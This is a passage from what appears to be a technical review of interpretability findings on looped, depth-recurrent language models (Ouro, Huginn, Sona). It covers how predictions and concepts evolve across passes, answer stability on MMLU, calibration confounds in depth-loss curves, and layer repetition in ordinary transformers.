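Wang and Reid found that, on Wikipedia text, Ouro's top-ranked token after three of its four passes matches the final one for 92% of tokens. The divergence from the final distribution falls from 1.7 after the first pass to 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. Ouro therefore satisfies the weak reading from one pass to the next, as its training encourages. The exit gate's results are less clear-cut, with an average probability of 34% for stopping after the third pass and 49% for stopping after the fourth.

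Within each pass, Ouro's readable guess disappears and returns instead of improving layer by layer. On eight test prompts, the logit lens's top token matched the token the model went on to write at only 1% to 7% of positions in the middle of a pass, but at 64% to 71% at the end. Blayney and colleagues saw the same pattern in the smaller Ouro, where the early layers of each later pass moved the stream back out of the output format.

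Intermediate concepts also appear and disappear across passes. For a question about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the Jacobian lens showed only words such as "footwear" in the first pass, then "Italy" in the second and third. However, a linear map fitted between the second and third passes could not transfer the concept. Wang and Reid conclude that each pass converts its result into a form close to output tokens and that the next pass derives the concept again.

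Ouro's next pass receives only the previous pass's output, so that output must still contain either "Italy" in a form the linear map misses or enough clues to derive it again. Edits to a concept had to continue through all remaining passes, because later passes otherwise tended to restore the original concept. This is consistent with the model repeatedly deriving the concept from clues the edit didn't change.

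Later passes seem to revise some ideas. On a similar question about the currency before 2002, "euro" became less prominent after the second pass, while "Italy" became more prominent in every pass, and Ouro correctly answered "lira". The number of passes needed also varied. "Paris" was available after one pass for an easy question, while the sum of 47 and 38 stabilized in the middle layers only in the fourth pass.

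In Huginn, concepts stay readable across passes. For a question about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", "Tokyo" appeared by the second or third of 16 passes and remained readable to the end. Two experiments suggest that the answer keeps depending on the injected input rather than being stored once it appears. When Wang and Reid cut off that input from pass 8 onward, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and soon reached chance. Huginn was never trained without its input, however, so removing it may have disrupted the computation in general. They then replaced the injected input with that of a prompt differing in one word. Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the change came at pass 12.

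The state evidently retains very little from more than a few passes back. It keeps showing "Tokyo" because each pass computes the answer again from the same text. A system also behaves this way when its fixed point depends on the input rather than the starting state. If the input changes, the state moves to a new fixed point.

### Stable answers and changing scores

*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) examines why a looped model's answer to a multiple-choice question can stay the same while its scores keep changing. An update may raise the scores of all the options together, widen the leading option's margin, or favor a rival that is too far behind to catch up. In one large set of Huginn runs, removing the shift common to all options reduced the measured change between passes by 45%.

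They also tracked Huginn's answers to 128 questions from MMLU, a broad exam, across 32 passes. The table compares the answer after an earlier pass with the final answer.

| Earlier pass | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 120 |

Between passes 4 and 32, Huginn changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the most common change was from one wrong answer to another. After pass 16, the few remaining changes brought no net gain. The model was approaching its own final answer, consistent with the weak reading, without becoming more accurate. The same test is less informative on a set of science questions because Huginn's final accuracy was 21%, below chance for four options. It did much better when scored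 on the text of the answers instead of their letters.

To check whether it mattered which option received which change in score, Luo and Yu shuffled the changes among the options. On MMLU, Huginn's leading answer stayed the same after 82% of the shuffled updates but only 78% of the real ones, so the real updates changed it somewhat more often than random assignment did. They found no clear difference in Ouro.

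### A warning about loss curves

Researchers often judge how well a model uses its depth by stopping it early and plotting the loss against the number of passes. Dau and colleagues show that this curve mixes several effects. Their main test model, Sona, has 543 million parameters and 16 ordinary layers, followed by two blocks with different weights. Each block runs four times, for eight runs in total, and a learned embedding marks the number of each run. Sona's loss on worked math solutions fell smoothly from 2.64 after one run to 1.22 after all eight.

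The central control always used eight runs but varied how many were distinct. The first $k$ runs proceeded normally, and run $k$ was then repeated until the total reached eight.

| What runs after the ordinary layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| First block once | 2.64 |
| First block eight times, all as run 1 | 1.96 |
| First block eight times, as runs 1 to 4 and then run 4 repeatedly | 2.00 |
| Both blocks four times each, as in training | 1.22 |

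Running a block eight times instead of once accounts for 48% of the total gain of 1.43, and bringing in the second block accounts for 55%. Using four distinct runs of the first block instead of one makes the result slightly worse (−3%). This share was also close to zero at two other stages of training. Dau and colleagues conclude that the distinct runs add nothing measurable, and that nearly half of the apparent benefit of depth isn't due to depth. They think the repeated runs mainly bring the stream into the range that the final normalization and unembedding learned to decode.

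That conclusion depends on what one counts as depth. The first block has the same weights in every run, so its "distinct" runs differ only in the embedding that marks the run number. Running it eight times on its own latest output is already a looped computation, and some of the 48% may be real progress. The control shows that the run number is unimportant, but it can't distinguish useful repetition from a better match with the final decoder. The second block's role is clearer, because it lowers the loss by 0.78 beyond what repeating the first achieves, as we would expect if different weights perform a different operation.

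A second control corrects the model's confidence by dividing all final scores by one number, the temperature, fitted separately at each depth. The best temperature was 1.45 after one run, meaning the model was overconfident, and 0.91 after all eight. The correction removed 26% of the gain from depth. This share overlaps with the others, so they can't be added together.

The cause seems to be training at a single depth. When Dau and colleagues trained Sona for another 1,000 steps with a random number of runs, the share due to miscalibration fell from 30% to 5%, whereas the same amount of extra training at the usual depth only reduced it to 27%. Random depth also reduced the total gap between one run and eight from 1.40 to 0.12. Much of the smooth curve therefore reflected the fact that the model hadn't been trained to predict after fewer runs.

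Huginn, which was trained with varying depth, passes the temperature test. Its best temperature hardly changed between 1 and 32 passes, while its loss fell by about 1.8, almost all of it in the first 16 passes. So extra passes can be useful, and Sona's results come from one small, undertrained model with a fixed depth.

The warning also applies to the logit lens, which in effect stops an ordinary transformer early. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on general text, fitting a temperature removed 16.5% of the loss gap between stopping after 4 layers and running all 28. Part of a fall in the lens's loss can therefore come from better-calibrated scores rather than a better ranking of the tokens.

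### One layer for tables

The clearest success for a single repeated layer is the small tabular model of Balef and colleagues, which classifies rows of a table from labeled examples by running one layer up to six times. It matched a model with six separate layers. A single layer without looping did clearly worse on two collections of real datasets, so the looped model's performance came from repetition and not just from a strong single layer.

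The task suits looping because the table contains all the information needed. The model doesn't have to store facts about the world, and it can apply one procedure repeatedly to the same examples. The small transformers that solved regression problems by gradient descent worked in a similar way. But the repeated layer was trained inside the loop, so the six-layer model may still have learned six different operations that predict equally well.

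A more direct test is to repeat a layer in a model that has already been trained with separate layers. Balef and colleagues tried this on larger tabular models. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of them, LimiX-16M and the first version of TabPFN, so those layers can evidently be useful when applied twice. Most layers showed no such benefit.

### Ordinary transformers

Ordinary language models do poorly on the same test. Dau and colleagues ran the first 14 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and then repeated the fourteenth, for a total of 28 layers. Perplexity was about 3.7 million, compared with 13,000 when they stopped after layer 14. Repetition also hurt Qwen3-1.7B at every depth except within two layers of the top. Both results agree with the damage that copies of the center layer caused in Llama 2 7B.

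As in the Llama test, repeated updates may cause these failures by making the residual stream vector too long, so the failures don't prove that the layers perform different operations. A fairer test would divide each repeated update by the number of repetitions. If the loss still rose sharply, the problem would be the direction of the updates and not just their length.

Measurements on unaltered models are also evidence against all layers sharing one operation. Wang and colleagues compared the directions of the updates in their trained models. In the looped models, the total updates from different passes, except the last, pointed partly in the same direction. In an ordinary 48-layer model, only the updates from nearby layers did. Dau and colleagues added a small disturbance to the stream and measured how it changed as it passed through the model. It shrank by about 11% per pass in Huginn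 but grew in two ordinary Qwen models, by 1% and 6% per layer. If all the layers moved the stream toward one endpoint, the disturbance should have shrunk. But disturbances also grew across Sona's passes, so sharing weights doesn't guarantee that they shrink.

Blayney and colleagues found that the layers inside the loop of Ouro, a looped model, specialize. Some spread attention widely and others concentrate it. The order of these patterns resembles the order across the full depth of an ordinary Llama model, and it repeats with each pass. One pass of Ouro therefore corresponds to an entire ordinary transformer rather than to one of its layers. In the converted Llama, the first and last layers kept their original roles, and the loop repeated the middle stages. Huginn was an exception, with attention patterns unlike those of any ordinary model they examined.

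The converted Llama shows that a group of middle layers can become reusable, but only after further training, which may have changed what the layers do. It is still unclear how a group behaves in a frozen model. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 method that loops blocks of pretrained models without retraining and divides each update by the number of passes. If such a loop lowered the loss on ordinary text, the strong reading could hold for groups of layers, though it fails for single ones.
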